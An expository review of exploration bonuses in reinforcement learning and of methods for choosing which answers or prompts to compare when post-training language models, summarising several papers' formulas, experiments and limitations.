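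## Does visiting more states mean learning more?

Exploration can serve three goals: visiting many states, reducing uncertainty about the environment, and finding a better policy. Suppose a warehouse robot has an accurate map of 100 aisles but doesn't know what a switch on one machine does. It would visit many states by driving down every aisle, but it would learn nothing. It could learn what the switch does by pressing it, without visiting a new aisle, but this would improve its policy only if the task involves the machine.

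The knowledge gradient and task-weighted Fisher information are designed to improve the policy. The most common exploration bonuses in deep reinforcement learning are designed for one of the other two goals, in the hope that a better policy will follow.

### Bonuses for visiting many states

The simplest exploration bonus adds 1/√n to the agent's reward for entering a state it has visited n times. This fails when states are continuous, because the agent almost never returns to exactly the same state. Dividing the states into a grid helps only in small problems. For a simulated two-legged walker with 26 state and action variables, ten divisions per variable would give 10²⁶ cells.

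The pseudo-counts in the 2016 work on Atari games don't need the grid. A statistical model gives the probability of an observation before and after training on it once more, and the pseudo-count is the number of earlier visits that would explain the rise. If the probability rises from 1/4 to 2/5, the pseudo-count is 1, because one visit out of four has become two out of five.

A different approach scores the whole pattern of visits. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, look for the policy whose visits have the highest entropy, meaning that they spread as evenly as possible over the states. Their algorithm builds up a mixture of policies:

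1. It estimates what share of its time the agent spends in each state under the current mixture.
2. It gives each state a reward of −ln(share). A state with 1% of the visits is worth 4.6, and one with 50% is worth 0.7.
3. It finds a policy that earns a high total of this reward, as in an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem.
4. It adds that policy to the mixture with a small weight and returns to step 1.

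Hazan and colleagues proved that the mixture gets as close as desired to the highest possible entropy. With finitely many states and actions, the data and computing time it needs grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. In small tests on a pendulum, a car in a valley and a simulated four-legged "ant", the method spread its visits more evenly than random actions, the only baseline.

Estimating the share of visits each state gets takes many runs of each policy. *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni, 2026) avoids these runs. It uses repeated updates, similar to those for a value function, to compute the policy that visits states most evenly. In deterministic grid worlds, this method was competitive with methods that need the runs.

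### Bonuses for reducing uncertainty

Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, reward the agent for information about how the environment works. The agent trains a neural network to predict the next state and keeps a Gaussian belief about each of the network's weights. After every step, its reward rises by

η × KL(new belief ‖ old belief).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the belief moved, and η sets the strength of the bonus. The information gain is this divergence averaged over the possible next states.

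Updating the belief fully after each step would be too slow, so VIME approximates the divergence from a single small update. The part due to the means of the weights is proportional to

Σ σᵢ² gᵢ²,

where σᵢ is the agent's uncertainty about weight i, and gᵢ is the slope of the observation's log-probability with respect to that weight. The squared slope is also the ingredient of Fisher information. An observation therefore earns a large bonus if it is sensitive to weights that the agent doesn't yet know well.

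Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME on three control tasks that gave a reward only for success, such as getting the car out of the valley. Agents that explored by adding Gaussian noise to their controls almost never reached the goal. *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) confirmed that VIME did much better than noise. Replacing VIME's belief with a more accurate one, while keeping the same policy-learning algorithm, improved exploration further on all three tasks.

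The strength of the bonus is hard to set. *MaxInfoRL* (Sukhija, Coros and colleagues, 2024) adjusts it automatically. The method estimates information gain from the disagreement among several models of the environment, and raises the bonus when the current policy gathers less information than a slowly updated copy of itself. The paper compares it with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that explores by keeping its actions random, and with four other ways of adding a bonus to SAC. Over five runs per task, MaxInfoRL performed best overall, while each of the others failed on some tasks.

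The gap was widest when Sukhija and colleagues added a penalty for large actions. Agents that explore randomly then tend to learn to do nothing, because small random movements reduce their reward without making progress on the task. MaxInfoRL still learned to swing up a pendulum within 10,000 steps. It learned slightly more slowly than SAC when a humanoid only had to stand still, which needs little exploration. It also needs more computation because it trains several models.

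### When counting visits and gaining information coincide

In one special case, visiting new states and gaining information are the same thing. Radji and Maillard (2026), in *Information-Based Exploration via Random Features for Reinforcement Learning*, treat the unknown as a function of the state and compute the information gain from one more visit as

½ ln(1 + φᵀ(Σφφᵀ + λI)⁻¹φ),

where φ is a list of features of the state, the sum runs over past visits, and λ is a small constant. If each state has its own feature, the matrix in brackets is simply a table of visit counts. With λ = 1, a state with n visits earns ½ ln(1 + 1/(n + 1)), which is 0.35 for a new state and 0.005 after 99 visits. Visits measure information here because every state is equally uncertain at the start and a visit to one reveals nothing about the others.

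For continuous states, Radji and Maillard use 1,024 random cosine waves as features, so nearby states share information. They update the matrix with only about 6% of the visited states, since otherwise the bonus shrinks too fast and exploration stops early. They compared their method, RFIG, with VIME, RND, PPO with no bonus, and a count-based bonus. Each method ran 32 times for a million steps on control, walking, maze and simplified Atari tasks, with standard settings.

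RFIG beat plain PPO and was competitive with the other bonuses. VIME did best on two walking tasks, including the ant, but did poorly on several others. RFIG did best on another walking task and on the game Breakout. Its main advantages are that it needs no extra neural network and behaves consistently across tasks.

### The noisy television

A bonus for prediction errors never runs out in front of the noisy television, because the agent can't learn to predict its random pictures.

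Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, distinguish two forms of the problem. The noise may already be present, like a flickering wall, or the agent may cause it, like a viewer with a remote control. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), rewards improvement in the agent's predictions:

bonus = ln(expected error of the previous model) − ln(error of the current model).

Strictly, the first term is an average of logarithms. If an update halves the error on some transition, the bonus is ln 2 = 0.69. For random pictures, the error stays the same on average, so the bonus is about zero. A second network learns to predict the previous model's error, so the agent doesn't need to store old models.

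Hou and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, the bonus is at least a constant times the information gain and is zero exactly when the gain is zero. This still allows a large bonus for a small gain, though they describe the bonus as a monotone indicator of information gain.

The table compares several bonuses on a continuous version of the car in the valley. It gives the percentage of 100 regions of the state space that each agent visited, averaged over five runs. In the noisy version, an extra control replaced what the agent saw with random numbers.

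| Bonus | Rewards | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPM | Improvement in predictions | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Ensemble | Disagreement among models | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| EDT | Distance in time from earlier states | 82.2 | 53.5 |
| EME | Difference between successive states | 89.2 | 32.5 |
| RND | Error in predicting a fixed random network | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| AMA | Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0 | 13.2 |
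| IDF | Prediction error on features the agent can control | 90.9 | 12.8 |

LPM's coverage fell the least when noise was added, but four methods covered more states without noise. LPM's lead over the ensemble in the noisy version is weak evidence because its result has a margin of ±14.6 points.

In a three-room maze with 2,176 states, LPM visited the most states in both noisy versions and was just behind EDT in the version without noise. On three Atari games, each tested with and without noise, LPM had the highest score in four of the six cases. EME had the highest score on Space Invaders without noise but scored zero with it. On Montezuma's Revenge, LPM began to score within 20 million steps, while RND needed about 50 million. Only these games measure task reward; the other tests here measure how much of the environment the agent saw.

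### Comparing policies by their evidence

Neither the number of states an agent visits nor its total bonus directly shows what it could learn from its data. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, propose a test that compares policies across a set of possible worlds, each one a way the environment might respond to actions. Policy A is at least as good as policy B if a single procedure can, in every possible world, turn A's history into one that looks exactly as if B had produced it. The procedure may use random numbers but doesn't know which world is real, and A may take longer to collect its data.

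The error of the best such procedure is the total variation distance between the imitation and the real history in the worst world, meaning the largest difference between their probabilities for any event. If the error is ε, an agent that uses the imitation instead of the real data loses at most ε in expected payoff on any later decision with payoffs between 0 and 1, so the test applies whatever the data is for. If A can imitate B but B can't imitate A, B is strictly worse. Viteri and colleagues ask which bonuses are maximized by a strictly worse policy.

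Their main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. In inspection mode, the machine shows whether the alarm will ever ring and then switches its display off. In play mode, the display shows random digits and colours that the agent partly controls, and the agent already knows the rule that produces them. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

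An agent that inspects can imitate one that plays by generating the display's output with its own coin tosses and copying the alarm signals from its record. The reverse is impossible, because however long the alarm has been silent, it might still ring later. If a policy inspects with probability s, its error is (1 − s)/2, so a policy that never inspects does no better than a coin toss.

### Which bonuses choose the wrong mode

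Visit counts favour play mode because the display keeps producing different observations. With a bonus of 1/√n, an agent that inspects collects a total bonus of about 200 over 10,000 steps, since nearly all its observations are the same. An agent that plays and uses both buttons equally collects about 364. Viteri and colleagues proved that for any task of 64 steps or more, every policy with the highest count bonus skips inspection.

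Bonuses for unpredictable observations fail for the same reason they fail with the noisy television. Empowerment, which rewards the agent for influence over its future observations, favours play because the buttons change the digits.

Viteri and colleagues used separate small problems for some of the other objectives. In each problem, the agent can take an action that reveals an unknown fact. The table shows how likely the best policy for each objective is to take this action, and the resulting error.

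| Objective | Problem | Probability of informative action | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely seen observations | Alarm | 0 | 1/2 |
| Unpredictable observations | Alarm | 0 | 1/2 |
| Empowerment | Alarm | 0 | 1/2 |
| Entropy of state visits | Three states | 0 | 1/2 |
| Entropy of actions and next states | Five states | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Skills that lead to different states (DIAYN) | Five states | 0 to 1/2 | 1/4 to 1/2 |
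| Information gain, discounted | Alarm | 1 | 0 |
| Information gain, total over unlimited time | Alarm | Any | 0 to 1/2 |
| Distance the belief moves | Four hidden bits | 0 | 1/2 |

An agent that maximizes information gain will inspect if later rewards are discounted or there is a deadline. With unlimited time and no discounting, it has no reason to inspect, because every policy yields the same 2 bits in total. Even an agent that only listens eventually becomes almost sure whether the alarm will ring.

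The last row concerns bonuses for how far the belief moves at each step. In this problem the agent can learn four random bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. If the bonus is the sum of absolute changes in probability, the agent earns 1.875 for learning all four bits at once and 1 for each bit it learns separately. Learning only three bits therefore earns more, a total of 3. Information gain avoids this because it totals 4 bits for learning all four and 3 for learning three.

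### Conditions that repair the bonuses

Viteri and colleagues proved that undiscounted total information gain always rewards a strictly better policy if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a positive probability. The same holds for the Brier reward, the sum of squared changes in belief.

The proof depends on the probability of the least likely world. If that probability is a, an average error of ε across worlds means an error of at most ε/a in any one of them. With 16 equally likely worlds, an average error of 0.001 means an error of at most 0.016 in each. The alarm has infinitely many possible delays, so their probabilities have no positive lower bound, and the error in some world can be large even when the average is tiny. The guarantee extends to some infinite sets of worlds under stricter conditions.

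They also constructed a score that works for any set of worlds. The score is 1 minus a weighted sum of errors, each measuring how badly a policy's data imitates one experiment from a list of possible ones. A strictly better policy always has a higher score, but no algorithm can compute the score for every policy. In some problems, no policy learns everything. For example, if the agent can read only one of two hidden bits, the weights in the score determine which one it chooses.

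### The planning study

Viteri and colleagues then computed the best short policies for several objectives in 22 sets of four or eight worlds, with two actions and two possible observations. Two of the objectives directly minimise imitation error, one averaged over 128 three-step experiments and the other on the hardest of them. They tested the data each policy had collected after three steps on the hardest of 32,768 four-step experiments. The average-error objective did better than the Brier reward in 18 sets, tied in two and did worse in two.

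In a second test, each method planned for three, four or five steps. The table shows the number of sets, out of 22, in which each method's data could be used to imitate six fixed three-step policies, one from each method, with an error of at most 0.02.

| Objective | Three steps | Four steps | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random actions | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Visit counts | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Information gain | 1 | 5 | 8 |
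| Brier reward | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Average imitation error | 1 | 4 | 14 |
| Largest imitation error | 1 | 4 | 16 |

Counting visits was hardly better than acting at random. With a tolerance of 0.05 at five steps, each succeeded in 12 sets, compared with 13 for information gain and 19 for the largest-error objective.

The imitation objectives have an advantage here because the tests measure imitation. An earlier benchmark instead measured how well an agent could guess facts about the world from its data. On ten sets of worlds, an imitation objective tied the Brier reward five times and lost to it five times. Viteri and colleagues also designed some of the later comparisons after seeing the cases, and they don't claim that any objective is best in general.

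The theorems concern the policies that maximise each bonus, not agents in training. A training agent tries many policies before it settles on one, so it might inspect the alarm machine early on and keep that data, even if its final policy always plays. The study also did not cover the learned image models used to compute pseudo-counts on Atari games.

The alarm example also depends on judging a policy by the possible world where it does worst. Under the prior that Viteri and colleagues use, an agent that plays and hears nothing for ten alarm signals gives a later ring a probability of only 0.1%. By skipping inspection, that agent takes longer to learn but ends up almost as certain.

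### Does broad data help later learning?

Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, tested whether exploratory data is useful for tasks chosen afterwards. In their procedure, ExORL, an agent first explores a simulated robot's environment for a million steps without reward. The researchers then choose a task and calculate the reward for each recorded step. Finally, an algorithm learns a policy from the recorded data alone, which is called offline learning. They compared nine ways of collecting data, including uniform random actions, and five learning algorithms, with ten runs each.

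On a two-legged walker, policies learned from exploratory data scored 106% higher, averaged over standing, walking, running and flipping, than policies learned from the data of an agent that had trained only to stand. The standing agent's data was good only for learning to stand. A mixture with only 25% exploratory data did nearly as well on new tasks as purely exploratory data.

Broad data also reduced the need for specialised algorithms. Algorithms designed for offline learning usually keep the policy close to the recorded actions, because value estimates for untried actions are unreliable. With exploratory data, TD3, a standard algorithm without this constraint, did better than them.

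Directed exploration produced much better data than random actions on the walker, but random data beat every directed method when a robot arm had to reach a target. The directed agents had moved the arm into distant positions that were useless for the task, while random actions kept the hand near its starting point. Every method, including random exploration, improved as the data budget grew from 100,000 to 10 million steps.

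### When broad coverage is the right goal

Broad coverage makes most sense when the agent doesn't yet know the reward. Yarats and colleagues relate their work to reward-free reinforcement learning, a theoretical problem in which an agent must collect enough data to find a nearly optimal policy for any reward specified later. Such an agent can't tell which parts of the environment will matter, so it has to learn about all the parts it can reach. The same applies if one dataset must be used for many tasks.

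Even then, equal coverage is not always best. Suppose an agent has 1,000 visits to divide among 100 rooms, and will later need to estimate the average outcome in one of them, chosen at random. If outcomes vary equally in every room, ten visits to each give the smallest average squared error. By the same rule as in policy evaluation, a room with nine times the outcome variance of the others should get three times as many visits as each of them. If the agent already knows which room it will need, it should spend all 1,000 visits there.

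## Do these criteria help in training language models?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. In reinforcement-learning terms, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model is the policy. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers train it further on feedback, such as a person's preference between two answers or an automatic check that an answer is correct.

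The model can explore by trying different answers to the same prompt, and the developer can explore by choosing which prompts and which pairs of answers to send to a judge. Both are usually done at random. A directed method might instead generate eight answers to a prompt, which make 28 possible pairs, and request a judgement on only the most informative pair.

### Choosing which answers to compare

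Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, treat this choice as a problem in experimental design. They assume that each answer has a hidden reward and that a person prefers the first answer with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ), where g is the gap between the two rewards. A gap of 1 gives 73%. The training method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the language model until its answer probabilities account for the judgements. The aim is the highest value of

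J = expected reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ original model),

where β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model.

For any policy, the shortfall in J is exactly β times the KL divergence from that policy to the best one. For a small parameter error Δ, this is about ½βΔᵀIΔ, where I is the policy's Fisher matrix. That matrix measures nothing about the world, but here it does the job of the task Hessian, because it gives the cost of each parameter error. What the agent learns comes from the comparisons. Let Σ be the average of vvᵀ over the chosen pairs, where v lists how the model's implied reward gap changes with each parameter. The criterion is to minimise

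tr(I Σ⁻¹),

which has the same form as tr(H F⁻¹).

Han and colleagues prove that, with high probability and for large enough n, DPO's shortfall after n comparisons is at most a constant times this trace divided by n. No other method of learning from the same comparisons can have a shortfall, averaged over a prior, below β/(2n) times the trace. Many other designs aim only to estimate the reward accurately. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) develops one of these, but leaves open how the accuracy of the reward estimate affects the final language model.

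Suppose two prompts have two possible answers each. The original model gives each answer half the time on the first prompt, but splits 99 to 1 on the second. The policy's Fisher information is 0.25 for the first prompt and 0.0099 for the second. By the square-root rule, 83 of 100 comparisons should go to the first prompt, which makes the trace 31% lower than an even split would.

The right weights depend on the best policy, which is unknown in advance, so the practical method uses the original model instead. Han and colleagues prove that this is close to optimal if training changes the model only slightly. The substitution can fail if, on the second prompt, people strongly prefer the answer that the original model gives 1% of the time. The best policy might then split evenly on that prompt too, and it would need as many comparisons as the first. The criterion also doesn't account for how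 predictable each judgement is. A comparison whose result is 95% certain gives only about a fifth as much information as an even one.

In simulations that matched the assumptions, the method had a smaller shortfall than choosing pairs uniformly at random, especially with few comparisons. Picking answers in proportion to their probability under the original model did badly. The method's shortfall was 4–44% smaller than that of Dope, a rival design, and 58–61% smaller than that of a one-batch version of ActiveDPO, another rival.

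In the first of two tests on language models, GPT-2-large learned to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. The method chose either 175 of 1,000 prompts or one of 28 pairs of answers for each prompt. In both cases it achieved a higher reward than the baseline at the same KL divergence. The baseline took the first 175 prompts or the first two answers. The model generates its answers independently, so the first two are equivalent to a random pair.

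In the second test, the method chose 50% or 60% of the 160,800 labelled pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset to train Pythia-2.8B. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the models trained on these pairs won more often than the baseline at all three levels of sampling randomness. The baseline used the first pairs in the dataset, which are a random sample only if the dataset is in random order. Each win rate comes from 500 prompts, so its standard error is about 2 percentage points.

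### Questions for a single user

*Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd et al., 2026) uses the environment form of Fisher information, where the unknown is one user's taste. Its method, ED-PBRL, shows the user four images at a time and asks which is best. Each image comes from a text prompt, which a neural network turns into 768 features. The taste is a set of 768 weights, one per feature, and the user is more likely to pick an image whose features have a higher weighted sum.

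The Fisher information from one choice is the covariance of the four images' features, weighted by the probability that the user picks each image. Those probabilities depend on the user's unknown taste, so the method sets all of them to ¼. A question is then informative if the four images differ widely. Four policies each build a prompt from a vocabulary in six steps. The method looks for the policies that together minimise tr(V F⁻¹), where the matrix V gives weight to differences between words of the same kind, such as two styles of lighting.

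With a fixed vocabulary, the search converges to the best set of policies. Schacht and colleagues also prove that the estimation error is at most a constant times the inverse Fisher information, so more information lowers this bound. One condition is that the squared length of the taste vector is at most 1/λ, where λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. Their simulations did not meet this condition, because λ was 100 and the vector had length 1.

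The experiment covered ten visual styles, with GPT-4.1-mini playing the user. After 50 rounds of six choices, the estimated taste predicted 60.4% of later choices, compared with 51.1% after random questions and 25% for guessing. Random questions did better on three styles, by 22.8 points in one case. The average gain across the ten styles was 9.4 points, with a standard error of about 5.

The test choices also came from the same sessions as the training choices, so each method was tested on its own kind of question. A question with four very different images may simply be easier. In simulations with a known taste, where the test was the same for both methods, ED-PBRL had lower errors than random questions for the three tastes tried.

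### When every answer fails

In mathematics and programming, a program can check each answer. A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores each one relative to the group's average. If every answer fails, all the scores are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. If each answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being correct, all eight answers in a group of eight will be wrong 99.2% of the time.

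Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, looked for signs that a model is about to solve such a prompt. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same 1,024 prompts for ten steps. On prompts that the model would soon solve, its failed answers had higher entropy near the beginning than on prompts that it went on failing. They turned this into a score:

d = average branching in the first 20% of the answer / average branching in the whole answer.

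Branching is e raised to the entropy of the next-token distribution, so it is 2 when the model is evenly split between two tokens. NAPO leaves GRPO unchanged if any answer in the group is correct. If all the answers are wrong, it rescales d so that the answer with the lowest d gets no penalty and the answer with the highest d gets a penalty of 1.

The justification runs through the policy's Fisher information:

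1. With respect to the model's raw scores for the tokens, the Fisher information at one token has a trace of 1 − Σp², where p are the token probabilities. This is 0.5 for an even choice between two tokens, 0.02 for a 99 to 1 choice, and zero for a certainty.
2. A penalty therefore hardly changes a token that the model chose with near certainty, and a uniform penalty wastes effort on such tokens.
3. For a fixed total of squared weights, the weights that most reduce the probability of the failed answers depend on how the answers' gradients overlap. If every pair of gradients is equally correlated, an answer with more Fisher information should get a larger weight.
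4. Entropy rises and falls roughly with Fisher information, and d stands in for entropy.

The last step is the weakest, because d is a ratio. Suppose one failed answer has a branching of 3 throughout, and another has a branching of 1.5 in the first fifth and no uncertainty afterwards. The first has about 14 times as much Fisher information per token, yet its d is 1 and the second's is 1.36. In a group of these two, NAPO would put the whole penalty on the second answer, which has less information.

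### Sensitivity is not information about the reward

Even an exact Fisher calculation would measure how far an update can move the policy, not what a failed answer reveals about which answers are correct. Suppose a model begins half its answers with "So" and half with "Thus", then chooses between two solution methods with odds of 9 to 1. The Fisher trace is 0.5 for the opening word and 0.18 for the method. But the opening word doesn't affect correctness, so a failed answer gives zero bits of information about it.

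Suppose only one of the methods can work, each is equally likely to be that one, and the right method succeeds 20% of the time. One attempt then gives about 0.11 bits of information about which method works. The choice that matters has the lower Fisher information. Zhu and colleagues accurately describe their quantity as the policy's "plasticity", but the theory gives no reason why changing the parts of the policy that move most easily should lead to a correct answer, so the case for NAPO has to rest on the experiments.

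The table gives the percentage of problems for which at least one of k answers was correct.

| Test set | k | Before training | GRPO | NAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC23 | 1 | 28.5 | 73.5 | 71.4 |
| AMC23 | 256 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 3.1 | 13.5 | 12.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 256 | 40.0 | 46.7 | 53.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 1 | 8.6 | 28.3 | 29.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 256 | 73.3 | 70.0 | 80.0 |
| Math-Beyond | 1 | 4.3 | 13.4 | 13.5 |
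| Math-Beyond | 256 | 39.8 | 33.7 | 35.9 |

NAPO's advantage appears with many attempts, as one would expect from a method for rarely solved problems, but it is small in absolute terms. At 256 attempts, the gain is two problems on one AIME set and three on the other, out of 30 in each. On AMC23 and Math-Beyond, the untrained model solved more problems in 256 attempts than either trained model.

Zhu and colleagues also compared NAPO with a uniform penalty of 0.1 on every failed answer in an all-failed group. NAPO scored 17.5 points higher on AIME 2024 at 256 attempts and 0.4 points higher on Math-Beyond. The uniform penalty is a weak baseline, since by their figures it left the model worse on AIME 2024 than before training (about 26% against 34% at eight attempts). Shuffling NAPO's penalties at random among the failed answers would be a stronger test of the ranking. The repeated evaluations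 used a single trained model per method, so they don't show how much the results vary between training runs.

On Llama-3.1-8B, with the same settings and 256 attempts, NAPO beat GRPO on AIME 2024 (37.8% against 33.3%) but lost on AIME 2025 (13.3% against 20.0%). For programming problems, Zhu and colleagues tested only the warning sign, on Qwen3-4B. A prompt that the model was about to solve had a higher early-entropy score than one it kept failing about 61% of the time, where 50% would be chance. NAPO adds only about 0.03% to the time of each training step.

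### The knowledge gradient for comparisons

In preference learning, each observation is a choice between two options, so the Gaussian arithmetic of the usual KG formula no longer applies. Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, found an exact formula all the same. They assume that a person prefers a to b if the difference in value plus some Gaussian noise of variance 1 is positive. If a wins, the estimated value of any option x rises by

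[φ(t)/Φ(t)] × Cov(x, a − b) / √(Var(a − b) + 1),

where t is the difference between the estimates of a and b, divided by the same square root. There are only two possible results, so the KG is the probability-weighted average of the best estimate after each result, minus the best estimate now.

For example, suppose the beliefs about two answers are independent, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After one comparison the winner's estimate is 0.46 and the loser's is −0.46, so the KG is 0.46. If the comparison were noiseless, the KG would be 0.56. The formula is exact only for a Gaussian belief. After the first comparison the belief is no longer Gaussian, so the agent has to approximate it as Gaussian.

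Wu and Gardner did not test KG on a language model. They searched for the maximum of six standard test functions with two to seven variables, using 100 comparisons after a short random start, and repeated each experiment 20 times. When comparisons between good options were wrong 10% of the time, KG beat random pairs and two other methods on all but one function. On another function, with noiseless comparisons, it did slightly worse than a simpler rule that ignores noise, because KG's formula assumed the comparisons were noisy. An answer from a language model has far more than seven variables, and the agent would need a reliable belief about the value of answers it has not seen.

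### A one-step rule learned from one-step rewards

Language-model agents often gather information during a task by searching, running code or calling other tools. *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) studies which rule such an agent learns to follow. In the paper's task, the agent must guess a hidden label. It can first call tools that give noisy clues, but each call reduces the reward for a correct guess.

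Wu and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, with different rewards and compared their choices with those of four known rules. Agents rewarded only for the final guess behaved most like the optimal planner, while agents rewarded for the immediate progress made by each call behaved most like the one-step knowledge gradient (KG). The second group learned to act like KG without being programmed to, because their reward measured progress only one step ahead.

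Such an agent has the same weakness as KG. Like the robot that was 90% sure of low friction, it gathers no evidence when one clue could not change its guess, even if two could.

Giving each call credit for a share γ of later progress fixed this. The learned behaviour switched from matching KG to matching the planner when γ was between 0.5 and 0.7, and above about 0.95 the two kinds of reward favoured the same actions in the test cases. The contrast between final and one-step rewards also appeared in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a pretrained language model that read the tools' descriptions in ordinary English, including rewordings not seen in training. The task was still small, with a fixed list of actions and known tool accuracies.

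### Information-directed sampling when questions cost something

Asking people questions also takes time and money. *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) studies a bandit problem that includes this expense. Each action succeeds with an unknown probability p, and a person prefers success to failure for that action with an unknown strength q. The average reward is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), but the agent never sees the reward. It can ask the person about an action at a cost of 1.

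Thompson sampling fails here because asking a question is never the best action, so the agent never asks. Without answers, its estimate of q stays at ½ and every action looks worth 0.5. An agent that asks at fixed intervals keeps losing reward each time it asks, and one that stops asking may have settled on the wrong action. Regret grows in proportion to time for both, and also for uniform exploration at a constant rate. Jeon and Van Roy proved that regret grows more slowly under IDS, because the agent asks when the information is worth the lost reward. This is a toy problem that doesn't involve a language model.

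Earlier the same year, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) tested ways of choosing which pairs of a language model's answers to compare. Double Thompson sampling did best. It draws two plausible reward functions from the agent's beliefs and compares the highest-scoring answer under each. It outperformed a rule that chose pairs only to maximise information.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report the largest gain in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma model on the choices of a simulated person, a reward model built on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. The agent kept an ensemble of reward estimates and used their disagreement to choose which answers to compare. It needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match a conventional method that used 200,000. They extrapolate to a 1,000-fold gain at a million comparisons.

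The conventional method collected all its comparisons from the original model before training began. The new agent updated itself after every 64 prompts, and its training signal included a small bonus that stopped performance from collapsing. Much of the tenfold gain may come from these two changes, so it doesn't measure how much information-directed choice adds to random choice. The "online" version is a closer comparison because it has both changes but picks two of sixteen answers at random.

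### A test in which random pairs held up

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, changed only how the agent chose pairs. They trained four models of up to seven billion parameters with DPO on fresh answers from the current model. The directed method picked the prompts with the highest entropy, then the pairs with the largest gap in estimated reward. Its win rates were no better than those of random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long.

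This counts against that method more than against Fisher information or KG, neither of which they tested. A pair with a large estimated gap has a predictable winner. With a gap of 3, the favoured answer wins with 95% probability, and the judgement carries less than a fifth of the information of an even comparison between equally different answers. Oh and colleagues also suggest that the model already knows a great deal before this training, and that random samples of its own answers may be varied enough to teach it the rest. That explanation would apply to any criterion.

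The directed method did help in one unstable case. When Gemma-2B was trained to give harmless answers, training on random pairs lowered its accuracy on general knowledge and reasoning tests by 9.6 or 12.4 points on average, depending on the judge, because training collapsed in some runs. With directed pairs, the change was less than half a point.

The quality of the judge mattered more than the choice of pairs. With a weak judge, models won more than 90% of comparisons while their accuracy on general tests fell by more than 10 points. Choosing pairs to get the most information from each judgement will also make a model learn a bad judge's mistakes faster.
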